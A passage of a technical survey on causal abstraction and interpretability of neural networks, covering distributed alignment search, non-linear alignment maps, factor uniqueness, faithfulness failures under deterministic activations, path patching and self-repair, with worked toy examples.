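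Another limitation of IIA is that it compares only outputs, whereas an exact transformation has to match every high-level variable. If a high-level variable has no effect on the output, errors in the arrows pointing to it can't lower the score.

According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, researchers could identify an entire causal model if they could run every intervention that sets variables to fixed values. If they can run only some of these interventions, they can also look at the weights. In the example with A and B, the weight from B to the output is zero, which rules out the wrong arrow without any experiment. Looking at the weights helps less in a dense network.

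### Groups made of directions

In the thirteen-unit network, each high-level variable has its own neurons, but training rarely produces this arrangement. Geiger and colleagues report that no direct grouping of the hidden neurons matched the circuit in a network trained on the same task. But after they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer, the circuit became a constructive abstraction of the network.

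Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding such rotations. The researcher proposes a high-level model and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each of its variables. For each test, DAS rotates the activations from the base and source runs, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base run with those of the source run, and rotates the result back before the network continues. It then keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent so that the patched outputs match the high-level model's predictions more often.

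An example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues shows why the rotation matters. A network with two binary inputs should output 1 only when both are 1. It stores the inputs in two hidden neurons after rotating them by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output unit effectively undoes the rotation and checks whether x₁ + x₂ = 2. If the base input is 0, 1 and the source input is 1, 0, patching in the stored value of x₁ from the source should produce the output for 1, 1, which is 1.

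The neurons have the values (0.34, 0.94) on the base input and (0.94, −0.34) on the source. Patching the first neuron gives (0.94, 0.94). The output unit then computes a sum of about 1.77 instead of 2, so it outputs 0. If we undo the rotation first, the base coordinates are (0, 1) and the source coordinates are (1, 0). Patching the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which becomes (1.28, 0.60) after rotating back, and the output is 1 as predicted. The hidden layer represents x₁ along its own direction, which doesn't line up with any single neuron.

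The partition still exists, but it divides the rotated coordinates instead of the neurons, and every neuron can contribute to every group. The results about quotient graphs apply if the unit graph also uses the rotated coordinates, which can change its arrows. In the example, each input affects both neurons but only one of the rotated coordinates, so the rotation reduces the number of arrows from four to two. A rotation can also add arrows, because functions such as max(0, ·) act on each neuron separately and therefore generally mix coordinates that combine several neurons. The arrows of a group graph therefore depend on the choice of coordinates as well as on the network.

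DAS chooses the coordinates to maximise agreement with a model the researcher has already proposed. A high score on the inputs used for the search is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on new inputs. The search also doesn't solve the earlier problem with A and B. If two models predict the same results for every intervention tested, those results can't show which model is right, whatever coordinates are used.

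### More directions than dimensions

A partition requires variables that one can set separately. Orthogonal directions qualify, but a layer has only as many of them as it has neurons. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, consider three concepts that correspond to three directions in a two-dimensional space. The three directions can't all be orthogonal to each other, so the space doesn't divide into one independent part per concept.

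Suppose the directions are at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and we measure each concept by how far the activations extend along its direction. The third measurement always equals the second minus the first, so we can't choose all three freely. Even when we set only two, the result depends on the order. If we start from zero, set the first concept to 1 by moving along its direction, and then set the second to 1 by moving along its own, the first rises to 1.25. In the opposite order, the first ends at 1 and the second at 1.25. These interventions therefore don't meet Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' requirement that interventions on different variables give the same result in either order.

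We can instead treat the activations as a sum of the three directions and use the amount of each as a variable. We can then set each amount freely, but the activations no longer determine the amounts. For example, one unit of the 60-degree direction gives the same activations as one unit of each of the other two added together. Learned dictionaries with more features than neurons have the same ambiguity, so choosing between descriptions requires a further rule, such as preferring those that use few features at once.

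Saulus and colleagues also allow overlapping groups, and they learn the high-level variables instead of asking a researcher to propose them. Suppose three units each have arrows to the same two later units, and the later units depend on the first three only through a single value. That value can be a high-level variable, called a factor. Three arrows into the factor and two out of it then replace the original six. A unit can belong to several factors. Saulus and colleagues prove that the model over the factors is a uniform transformation of the model over the units when all influence between the units passes through such factors and the factors have no noise of their own.

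To recover the factors from data, they must also assume that each factor has some units that affect it and no other factor, and some units that it alone affects. They tested the method on simulated systems with known factors and on a neural network trained on arithmetic, where they could judge the result only qualitatively.

Some variables don't correspond to separate directions. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of the activations encodes the symbol and their order of magnitude encodes its position. If the same symbol appears in two positions, both are stored along the same line, so no rotation can separate them. A nonlinear change of coordinates might separate them, but allowing more kinds of transformation in the search also makes it easier to find a match for a wrong model.

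## Many groupings can fit the same network

Several high-level models may pass the same intervention tests, so passing every test does not show that the network works the way a particular model does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) found that, in small networks, several algorithms aligned with the same network and one algorithm aligned with different parts of it.

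### Counting the alternatives

Redundancy alone produces many alternatives. In the toy network described earlier, two nodes copy the input and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Suppose there are ten copies instead. If we keep any non-empty set of copies and ablate the rest to zero, the output is still correct for both inputs, so 1,023 circuits pass the ablation test. Even if we accept only the smallest circuits, ten remain, each keeping a single copy.

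There are 115,975 ways to partition ten units into groups. If the unit graph is right, every one of these partitions has a quotient graph with exactly the right edges. We therefore can't choose a partition by checking whether its edges are correct. Each partition has only one quotient graph, so the ambiguity lies in the choice of partition, and in the choice of maps when researchers change the coordinates or summarise the groups.

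Some causal models that fit the same network are compatible. A model of the equality task with variables for both comparisons and a model with a variable for only the first can both be right, because the smaller model just omits the second comparison. Other models have conflicting causal relations. Geiger and colleagues give an example with the same four binary inputs as their earlier circuit. D₁ is 1 when A₁ and A₂ are equal. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output C copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on C.

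Let B₁ = D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Then B₂ is 1 exactly when A₃ and A₄ are equal, and C is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal. These variables give the earlier circuit again, with arrows from both B₁ and B₂ to C.

The two descriptions also agree under intervention. On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0. To set B₁ to 0 while keeping B₂ at 0, we have to set D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1. C then becomes 1, as the earlier circuit predicts. The change in D₂ caused this, and setting D₁ alone to 0 would have left C at 0. B₁ and D₁ always have the same value in ordinary runs, but anyone who treats them as the same variable will wrongly infer an edge from D₁ to the output.

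### Any algorithm that solves the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such redescriptions are almost always available. Their theorem concerns alignment maps, which are reversible functions that replace the activations of a layer with an equal number of new coordinates. The rotations in distributed alignment search are one kind. The theorem allows any reversible function and has five premises:

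1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output, without ties.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable in the algorithm a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
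5. The network solves the task.

Given these premises, any algorithm for the task aligns perfectly with the network under every intervention that patches in values from other runs. The fifth premise limits this result to algorithms for the task the network performs, so an algorithm that sorts numbers can't align with a network that compares shapes. Two algorithms that compare shapes in completely different ways will both align with that network.

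The second and third premises are the most open to doubt. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second premise holds with probability one for transformers with random weights. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs with the same activations. The third premise can fail when a language model has too few dimensions to make every word in its vocabulary the top prediction, though they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

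The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Unless a layer is patched, only countably many activations can occur in it, so the map can give each activation a code in which any single coordinate identifies that activation. Each coordinate is then enough to determine any of the algorithm's variables in that layer.

Patching a layer mixes coordinates from different runs and creates combinations that would not otherwise occur. The map has to turn each combination back into activations, and almost nothing restricts which ones. The proof therefore maps each combination to activations from which the rest of the network produces the algorithm's output for that combination. By the third premise, such activations exist. The patched network gives the right answer because the map was built using the algorithm's outputs.

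### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues tested this on two tasks, comparing groups of actual neurons, linear maps, and nonlinear maps built from reversible neural networks.

The equality task used four objects, each a list of four numbers, and a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. The trained network was over 99 per cent accurate. One algorithm computes both comparisons separately, another computes only the first comparison as a separate step, and a third stores the first object for later use.

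In the name task, a language model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm has one internal variable, for the order in which the names appear. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task.

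| Task and algorithm | Network | Map | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, one or both comparisons | Trained | Linear | Much lower in the third layer |
| Equality, one or both comparisons | Trained | Nonlinear | Nearly perfect in every layer |
| Equality, both comparisons | Untrained | Most complex nonlinear map | Over 80 per cent in the first layer |
| Equality, stored first object | Trained | All three kinds | About 50 per cent |
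| Names | Untrained, all sizes | Nonlinear | 100 per cent |
| Names | Trained, 410 million parameters | Linear | Nearly perfect |

The results for untrained networks go beyond the theorem, because these networks don't solve the task. An untrained network has learned nothing about names, but its activations still contain the sentence, and a flexible enough map can learn to do the task itself. The 80 per cent on the equality task is well above the 50 per cent or so expected from guessing.

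With linear maps, the comparisons seem to be accessible in the first two layers and much less so in the third, but this difference disappears with nonlinear maps. A researcher who uses these scores to decide which layer a node belongs to would therefore draw different graphs with different maps.

The theorem implies that a perfect map also exists for the algorithm that stores the first object, although the training results make this algorithm look like an exception. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on 1,280,000 examples, its accuracy on the training examples did not exceed 55 per cent. With only 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99 per cent. They conclude that the map could memorise a small sample but probably lacked the capacity for the complicated function in the proof.

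### Restricting the maps

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, which can't look up answers in this way. Geiger and colleagues list studies in which researchers used linear maps to find the relevant variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. Their definition of implementing an algorithm also depends on the class of maps allowed. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own during training, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start.

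Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit they can't justify the intuition formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

A linear map can also find a mechanism that the network doesn't use. Suppose the input x is 1 or −1, units u and w both copy x, unit v is always 0, and the output is w + 2v. Only w carries the input to the output. Rotating the pair (u, v) by 45 degrees gives the coordinate s = (u + v)/√2. With base input 1 and source input −1, patching s changes (u, v) from (1, 0) to (0, −1), so the output changes from 1 to −1, the source's output. The reverse patch works too, so a model in which s carries x to the output scores 100 per cent, even though u has no arrow to the output and v never varies in an ordinary run.

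Patching u and v separately would reveal this, because neither patch changes the output. Sutter and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that patching a subspace can change a model's behaviour through such a parallel pathway. Wu and colleagues replied that these illusions may come from particular evaluation setups, and that whether they count as errors depends on how a cause is defined.

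Restricting the maps also misses any variable that the network stores nonlinearly, like those in the small recurrent networks mentioned earlier. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in language models. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, while Sutter and colleagues count days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a helix as evidence for nonlinear representations. Part of the disagreement is about what "nonlinear" means. A circle lies in a plane, which a linear map can isolate as a group of two coordinates, but no single coordinate gives the day.

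### New inputs and untrained controls

Another response is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. The scores above come from new examples, but in the name task those examples reused the names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names not used in training, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned something about the particular names rather than a general rule about word order.

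This test is useful, but someone has to decide how different the new inputs should be. A map that generalises to new sentences can fail on new names, and one that generalises to new names might fail in another language. The test also can't distinguish two models that make the same predictions for every kind of patch tested, as in the earlier example where every test patched A and B together.

We can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network to check how much of the score is due to the map. If an eight-layer map scores nearly 100 per cent before and after training, its score is not evidence of what training produced. A simpler map that scores well only after training is better evidence.

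Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to read a concept from a network's activations. They tried comparing probes with controls for memorisation, plotting accuracy against complexity, and preferring the probe with the shortest description. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled how to weigh a probe's complexity against its accuracy. Penalising complexity also counts against a correct description when the network stores a variable in a complicated way.

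### Accepting several descriptions

A network may not have a single correct high-level model. Geiger and colleagues point out that people describe the same computation at different levels of detail, and that the model with the best fit may not explain the most. Suppose a network behaves like the equality circuit except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. A model that includes this exception fits perfectly. The simpler circuit fits less well but may predict more, and it lets us describe the exception as an error.

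This is reasonable when the descriptions are compatible, or when someone needs predictions only for the kinds of intervention already tested. It is less satisfactory when the descriptions disagree about an intervention someone wants to make. In the example with D₁ and D₂, someone who wants to control the output by changing D₁ needs to know that D₁ has no effect. If we accept both graphs, we must state for each one which changes to the actual units count as changing its variables. For B₁, that means changing D₂ as well.

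### When the grouping is unique

Under stronger assumptions, the grouping can be unique. Saulus and colleagues show when this is true of their factors, the variables described earlier that carry influence from some units to others. Suppose units a, b and c come before units p, q and r, with a 1 in this table for each arrow:

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |

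Two factors can produce this pattern. F receives arrows from a and b and sends arrows to p and q, and G receives arrows from b and c and sends arrows to q and r. Unit b can reach q through either factor, but the entry for b and q is still 1 because the table records only whether there is an arrow. A table's Boolean rank is the smallest number of factors that can reproduce it in this way, which is 2 here. If each of the six units stood for ten units with the same connections, the factors would reduce 700 arrows to 80.

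An anchor is a unit that belongs to only one factor on a given side. Here, a sends arrows only to F and c only to G, while p receives arrows only from F and r only from G. Saulus and colleagues prove that if every factor has an anchor on both sides, the factors are unique apart from their order.

We can find them from the table. Row b contains all the 1s in row a and more, so it can't belong to an anchor. Rows a and c contain no smaller non-zero row, so a and c are anchors, and their rows show where the two factors' outgoing arrows go. By the same reasoning, p and r are anchors, and their columns show where the factors' incoming arrows come from. Since a has an arrow to p but not to r, a and p belong to the same factor.

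Without anchors, there can be several answers. Saulus and colleagues give a table with 0s on the diagonal and 1s everywhere else:

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Its Boolean rank is 3. The three factors could each receive one arrow and send two, or each receive two and send one. Both produce the same arrows between units but group the units differently.

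The connections between factors don't determine the factors' values. We can relabel a factor's values in any reversible way if we adjust the equations that use them. Saulus and colleagues prove that if the factors are linear functions of the units that feed them, or the units are linear functions of the factors, only each factor's scale and zero point remain undetermined. This relabelling is harmless because it never mixes factors, whereas the maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem can mix every coordinate in a layer.

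### Simulations and a network that tests divisibility

The uniqueness theorem requires a correct unit graph. To infer that graph from data, Saulus and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden common causes, that the unit graph has the Markov property and is statistically faithful, and that each factor receives arrows from at least two units.

They tested the method on simulated systems with anchors, 16 to 128 units and 3 to 8 factors, and gave it the correct number of factors. The average correlation between the learned and true factors was 0.83 over 13 settings when at least one side was linear, and 0.63 when both sides were nonlinear.

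Factors can correlate with the true ones even when they are mixed together, so these correlations should be compared with a baseline. In six of the settings, Saulus and colleagues randomly rotated either the true or the learned factors before comparing them. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.70 with rotation, compared with 0.73 to 0.93 without it. The method therefore does better than a random mixture, but not by much in some settings.

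They then trained five networks, each with three hidden layers of 32 units, to decide whether numbers below one million are divisible by 6. The method learned three factors from the 96 activations, recorded in ordinary runs and in runs that changed one neuron at a time. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The best correlation with divisibility by 3 was only 0.06, though a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships gave 0.32. The digit sum, which people use to check divisibility by 3, scored 0.16 on that measure, about the same as the 0.14 for divisibility by 5, which is irrelevant to the task.

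The best correlation with divisibility by 6 was 0.37. A factor that tracked divisibility by 2 perfectly and nothing else would have a correlation of about 0.45 with divisibility by 6, so this result is not evidence of a separate factor. The experiment found one expected variable clearly and the others weakly or not at all. Saulus and colleagues note that the networks may solve the problem in some other way. They leave for future work the more direct test of changing a factor and seeing whether the network's answer changes as predicted.

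### Are there anchors in trained networks?

Saulus and colleagues consider anchors fairly plausible in large systems. Some marker genes identify a single cell type, and some neurons in a large network may contribute to only one concept even if most contribute to many. The theorem needs only one such unit on each side of each factor.

But an anchor must have no connection to the other factors, so a single extra arrow can remove it. Suppose a in the first table also has a weak arrow to r. Rows a and b are now identical, and the factors are no longer unique. In one possible grouping, a and b feed F, all three units feed G, and G feeds q and r. The table would be the same whether F feeds p alone or all of p, q and r.

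In a dense network, the theorem gives a unique answer, but it is just the chain of layers, which would be the same before training. In the divisibility networks, every unit has an arrow to every unit in the next layer. The exact graph over the 96 hidden units therefore has Boolean rank 2, with one factor between the first and second layers and another between the second and third, and every unit is an anchor. To find anything more specific, the method has to leave out connections that exist in the network, which it does by limiting how many connections the factors can have. The anchors it finds may be a product of that limit.

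## Activations that depend on one another

The theorems about inferring group graphs from independences assume noise in every unit, which trained networks lack. Their units therefore depend on one another more tightly than the theorems allow, and independence tests remove real edges from the graph. Researchers can avoid these tests by changing activations directly, but that method has its own problems.

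### Real edges that independence tests delete

In a chain X → Y → Z, where Y = 2X and Z is Y plus some noise, Y causes Z. But X determines Y, so once X is known, Z adds no information about Y. Y and Z are therefore independent given X, even though an edge joins them. Li, Dai and colleagues point out in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (2024) that deterministic relations always violate statistical faithfulness.

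Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, describe how the PC algorithm handles such a chain. It deletes the edge between Y and Z because they are independent given X, and the edge between X and Z because they are independent given Y. This leaves Z with no edges, although X and Y both affect it.

The problem is worse when each group is a whole layer. Without skip connections, conditioning on one layer makes every later layer constant. If different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer, as Sutter and colleagues found in their small network, conditioning on that layer makes the earlier ones constant too. Suppose the input and three hidden layers form four groups, so the correct graph is a chain with three edges. Because each group determines the others, any two are independent given either of the remaining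 two. If the PC algorithm works through the pairs in order, it deletes five of the six possible edges and keeps only the one between the last two layers, because by then neither has another neighbour to condition on. A variant that fixes the possible conditioning sets at the start of each round deletes all six.

A cruder test, such as one based on linear correlation, can keep the edges because it fails to detect some nonlinear dependence. Suppose X is symmetric around zero, Y = X² and Z is Y plus noise. X and Y have no linear correlation, so the test doesn't detect that X determines Y, and it keeps the edge between Y and Z. But the same test would also put an edge between two separate units that compute X² and |X| from X, although neither unit affects the other.

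Li and colleagues propose a method for data in which only some variables are deterministic, such as body mass index, which is calculated from weight and height. The method identifies these variables and ignores an independence between two variables if the conditioning set determines either one. It then searches around the deterministic variables for the sparsest graph that has the Markov property. This works only if all the sparsest graphs imply the same independences. The chain above doesn't meet this condition, because Y ← X → Z also has two edges and the Markov property, so the method can't determine whether X or Y is the direct cause of Z.

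### A group and its mean in the same graph

Including both a group's summary and its members in a graph also introduces a deterministic relation. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a group of variables, their mean M, and a variable Z equal to M plus noise. Z is independent of the members given M, and independent of M given the members, but it still depends on the members and M taken together.

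No acyclic graph has exactly these independences. Under the separation rules, if M separates Z from the members and the members separate Z from M, then Z must also be separated from both M and the members when nothing is conditioned on. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that this is why causal abstraction uses two models with a map between them, instead of one graph that contains both levels.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a list of independent factors, such as coin flips or separate inputs. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors, and the paper proves that this is equivalent to being independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors. Conditioning can enlarge a history. For example, once we know that two coins landed the same way, the history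 of the first coin includes both coins.

In a network with independent inputs, recorded activations can reveal little about the paths between hidden units. For example, let h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), let k copy h, and let m compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) directly from the inputs. Only k depends on h, but k and m have the same value in every run, so no record of ordinary activations can show which of them has the arrow from h.

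The words in a text depend on one another. One can always treat the whole text as a single factor, but then all the activations that vary depend on that factor, so the theory implies no independences between them.

### Which results about groups still hold

The earlier results fall into three classes, depending on whether they rely on the graph alone, on the Markov property, or on statistical faithfulness.

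| Result | What it relies on | Does it hold in a feedforward network? |
|---|---|---|
| The quotient graph has no spurious or missing edges | A correct unit graph | Yes |
| Groups with no directed path between them have no influence | A correct unit graph | Yes |
| The chain condition makes every apparent cause a true cause | A correct unit graph | Yes |
| Groups that the graph separates are independent | The Markov property | Yes, if the inputs are independent or form one group |
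| Groups that are independent given others have no edge | Adjacency faithfulness | No |
| Sufficiently connected groups have a faithful graph | Full faithfulness | No |
| The conservative PC algorithm is correct for groups | Adjacency faithfulness | No |

For the Markov property, Wahl and colleagues assume for convenience that every combination of values has a positive probability density. This assumption is false in a network, where many combinations never occur, but the Markov property does not require it. Any acyclic model with independent outside influences has the property, for sets of variables as well as single ones.

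Results that rely on faithfulness fail here because faithfulness doesn't hold. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* lists deterministic relations as one way even adjacency faithfulness can fail. Wahl and colleagues note that failures inside a group don't matter for the edges between groups. This is why testing a whole group recovered the edge in Ninad and colleagues' example with a redundant member. But in a network, units in one group also determine units in another, and testing whole groups makes this problem worse because a large group determines more of the network than a single unit does.

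If there is no cancellation, a real edge disappears only when the conditioning set determines the group at one end of it. Researchers can check for this by measuring how well the conditioning groups predict each group being compared. If they predict either group nearly perfectly, finding independence is not evidence against an edge. Such cases may be common. For example, if ten numbers describe the input and a layer combines them linearly, almost any ten of its units determine the activations of all the others.

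### Adding noise

Random inputs don't solve the problem. They make the activations vary, but Y is still a function of X whatever distribution X has.

Adding independent noise to each unit removes the determinism. Suppose Y now equals 2X plus noise, and Z equals Y plus noise of the same variance. Given X, the correlation between Y and Z is 1/√2, or about 0.71, however small the noise is. Edges into a unit with many inputs are harder to detect. If Z adds up 100 units like Y, each has a correlation of only about 0.10 with Z given X. Grouping the 100 units helps, because together they account for 99 per cent of the variance in Z that X doesn't explain.

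Weak dependences remain a problem even when every variable has its own noise. Olko and colleagues generated 90 datasets from random causal models with five variables and searched all possible graphs for the best fit, using the same kind of neural networks that generated the data. They recovered 35 of the 90 graphs with 8,000 samples, only one more than with 2,500.

Noise also changes the network under study. In the earlier example of a spurious path, y = max(0, x) and z = max(0, −y), so x never affects z. If we add noise to y and set x to −1, y is negative about half the time, and z is then positive. If we set x to 3 and the noise is small, z stays at zero. So x does affect z in the noisy network.

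Since the researchers generate the noise themselves, they can also skip the independence tests and compare the noise directly with later activations. This is a randomised experiment, and changing activations by hand is a simpler version of it.

### Total and direct effects

The total effect of group A on group B is the change in B when we replace A's activations and let the rest of the network recompute. The direct effect is the change in B when we replace A's activations but hold every group except A and B at its original values. Only the direct effect corresponds to an edge in the quotient graph.

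Path patching measures the direct effect. Wang and colleagues used it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to find a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small. For two groups, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input and record every activation.
2. Run it on a source input and record the activations in A.
3. Recompute B on the base input, giving it A's source values but keeping all other groups at their base values.
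4. To see whether this change matters for the output, run the base input again with B set to its new values, and let everything after B recompute.

If B spans several layers, step 3 recomputes its members in order, so influence that passes directly from one member of B to another counts as direct, but influence that leaves B and returns through another group does not.

Suppose groups A, C and B each have one unit, called a, c and b, and c copies a. The table shows what happens to b when a changes from 0 to 1, for four ways of computing b.

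| How the network computes b | Total effect | Direct effect, with c held at 0 | Effect through c, with b still receiving a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c − a | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| max(0, a + c − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| min(1, a + c) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first row has no arrow from a to b. In the second row, the total effect is zero despite the arrow because the two routes cancel. In the third row, the direct effect is zero because c is held at 0, and b is 1 only if a and c are both 1. If c were held at 1, b would change with a, and the direct effect would no longer be zero. A direct effect of zero with the other groups held at one set of values therefore doesn't rule out an arrow.

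The fourth row computes "a or c", and its result depends on the direction of the change. Starting from a = c = 1, reducing a to 0 while holding c at 1 leaves b at 1, so the direct effect of a on b is zero.

### Backup units and self-repair

The usual ablation test makes this kind of change, which is why ablating A or B alone revealed no edge in the earlier toy network with two copies of the input. Ablating both at once changes the output from 1 to 0. Ablating one group at a time therefore reveals the edge to the output if A and B form one group, but misses both edges if they are in different groups.

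With ten copies, the ablated group has to include all ten, and testing every possible group generally isn't feasible. Bleher (2026) notes in *The Tangled Web They Weave* that the number of ways to choose one group to change and another to observe grows as 3ᴺ for N units, because each unit can be in the first group, the second or neither. For 20 units, that is about 3.5 billion ways.

Language models contain backups of this kind. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. They found that some attention heads, which move information between words, copied the name to the output. When they ablated these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over.

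*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour between whole attention layers, where a later layer compensates for the loss of an earlier one. The compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so might have explained why models develop backups.

Such compensation creates a gap between direct and total effects. Suppose a layer adds 5 to the score of the correct word, but ablating the layer lowers the score by only 2. The layer's direct effect is 5 and its total effect is 2, so later layers have restored the other 3. These later layers change in response to the ablation, unlike the second copy in the toy network, which never changes. The compensation is therefore evidence that the ablated layer influences the later ones, and a graph without those edges would be wrong.

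Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads across several families of models and a broad sample of text. Self-repair was common but incomplete, though it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss. They found that changes in the final normalisation step, which rescales activations before the model computes its output, could restore up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

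A simplified example shows how rescaling can have this effect. Suppose the final activations are (4, 3), and the model divides them by their length, 5, and uses the first number, 0.8, as its score. Removing a head that contributed (2, 0) leaves activations of (2, 3). Dividing by the old length would give a score of 0.4, but the new length is about 3.6, so the score is about 0.55. The rescaling recovers more than a third of the loss, even though no other head changes its output.

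Ablating a group avoids some of these problems, but it tests the group only as a whole. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) links features in different layers that tend to be active together, then sets all the features in a connected component to zero and measures the change in the model's next-word probabilities. A large change is evidence that the component affects the output, but not for the edges inside it, since two features can be active together just because both respond to the same word.

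### States the network never reaches

Setting some activations while leaving others alone can produce combinations that no input produces. Suppose a and b both copy an input x that is 0 or 1, and a later unit computes d = max(0, a − b). The output is a − 5d. In ordinary runs a and b are equal, so d is 0 and the output is x.

When x is 1, ablating b makes d equal to 1 and lowers the output from 1 to −4. Ablating a, or both a and b, lowers the output only to 0. The single ablations make b seem five times as important as a, although b contributes nothing to the output in ordinary runs. Checking the range of each unit separately would not expose the problem, because a = 1 and b = 0 both occur in ordinary runs, but never together.

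The arrow from b to d is still real, since d depends on b. An ablation is therefore good evidence about the equations but can be misleading about what the network does on real inputs. Patching whole groups is safer when the groups read separate input variables. In the thirteen-unit network, for example, if h₁ and h₂ come from one binary input and h₃ and h₄ from another, some binary input always produces all four values together. This isn't guaranteed for groups that read the same variables.

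Bleher avoids impossible combinations of activations by changing the input until the chosen units are suppressed, then letting the unmodified network compute everything else. In the network with a and b, changing x to 0 suppresses both units, so the method finds a link from a to b and another from b to a. These links show that a and b vary together, but the method can't determine which one affects the output.

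The same thing happened in a small network that Bleher designed by hand to classify points into four quadrants. The strongest links ran in both directions between the unit for a quadrant and the two first-layer units that detect its coordinates, although a later unit can't affect an earlier one. Bleher interprets such links as evidence that units represent a common feature, whereas an edge in a causal graph means that one unit affects another. Untrained networks also produced link structures of comparable size, and in one architecture, five of their twelve structures were larger than the trained network's structure for the same quadrant.

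### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Impossible states can also make a patch on a direction look successful. In the earlier example where u and w copy the input and the output is w + 2v, patching the coordinate (u + v)/√2 made the output follow the source input, although u has no arrow to the output and v is always 0 in ordinary runs. This happens because the patch adds part of the difference in u between the two inputs to v, which does affect the output.

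Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and describe v as a "dormant parallel pathway". They found examples in factual recall and in a task of choosing between two names. They also gave an example of successful patching in the names task, using earlier work on the circuit to decide where to look.

Wu and colleagues objected in their reply that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. A direction can be partly disconnected from the output without being misleading. Suppose we patch (u + w)/√2 instead. Both u and w change from 1 to −1, and so does the output. Half of this direction is disconnected, since u has no arrow to the output, but the patched state is exactly the one the network produces on the input −1. The first patch is misleading because v never has the value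 −1 in an ordinary run.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) used the Earth Mover's Distance to measure how far common interventions move activations from their natural distribution. This is the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Patching along the difference between two averages, patching with a learned dictionary of features, and distributed alignment search all produced larger distances than the baseline, which compared natural activations with each other. This happened even when the patched models behaved as the researchers expected, so good behaviour is not evidence that the activations are natural.

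The paper distinguishes harmless changes, which don't affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that are normally dormant. How far a change moves the activations isn't enough to tell which kind it is. In the example with u, v and w, setting u to 100 moves the activations a long way but leaves the output unchanged. Changing v from 0 to −1 moves them much less, but reverses the output on the input 1.

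### Checking one edge between two groups

To find out whether group A has an edge to group B, a researcher can combine these methods:

1. Look for a connection from a member of A to a member of B that doesn't pass through another group. If the architecture has none, or all such weights are exactly zero, there is no edge.
2. Use path patching to replace all of A while keeping every other group at its base values. Any change in B beyond rounding error proves a direct influence, because the network has no noise that could have caused it.
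3. If B doesn't change, swap the base and source inputs, then hold the other groups at values from further runs. This can reveal "or" and "and" relations that a single test misses.
4. If B does change, check whether the network ever produces that combination of activations. One can search for an input that produces it, or compare its distance from recorded activations with the distances among those recordings. If no such input turns up, the edge belongs to the mechanism but may carry no influence in ordinary use.
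5. Measure the total effect as well. If it is much smaller than the direct effect, look for cancellation or self-repair along other routes.
6. Repeat the test with single members of A and B to find which units carry the influence. Anyone who wants to chain the edge with another needs this information.

In a dense network, nearly every later group will pass the second check, so the size of the effect matters more than whether there is one. Dividing the change in each unit of B by that unit's usual variation between runs gives a measure that doesn't depend on each unit's arbitrary scale.

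## Supernodes: feature groups in language models

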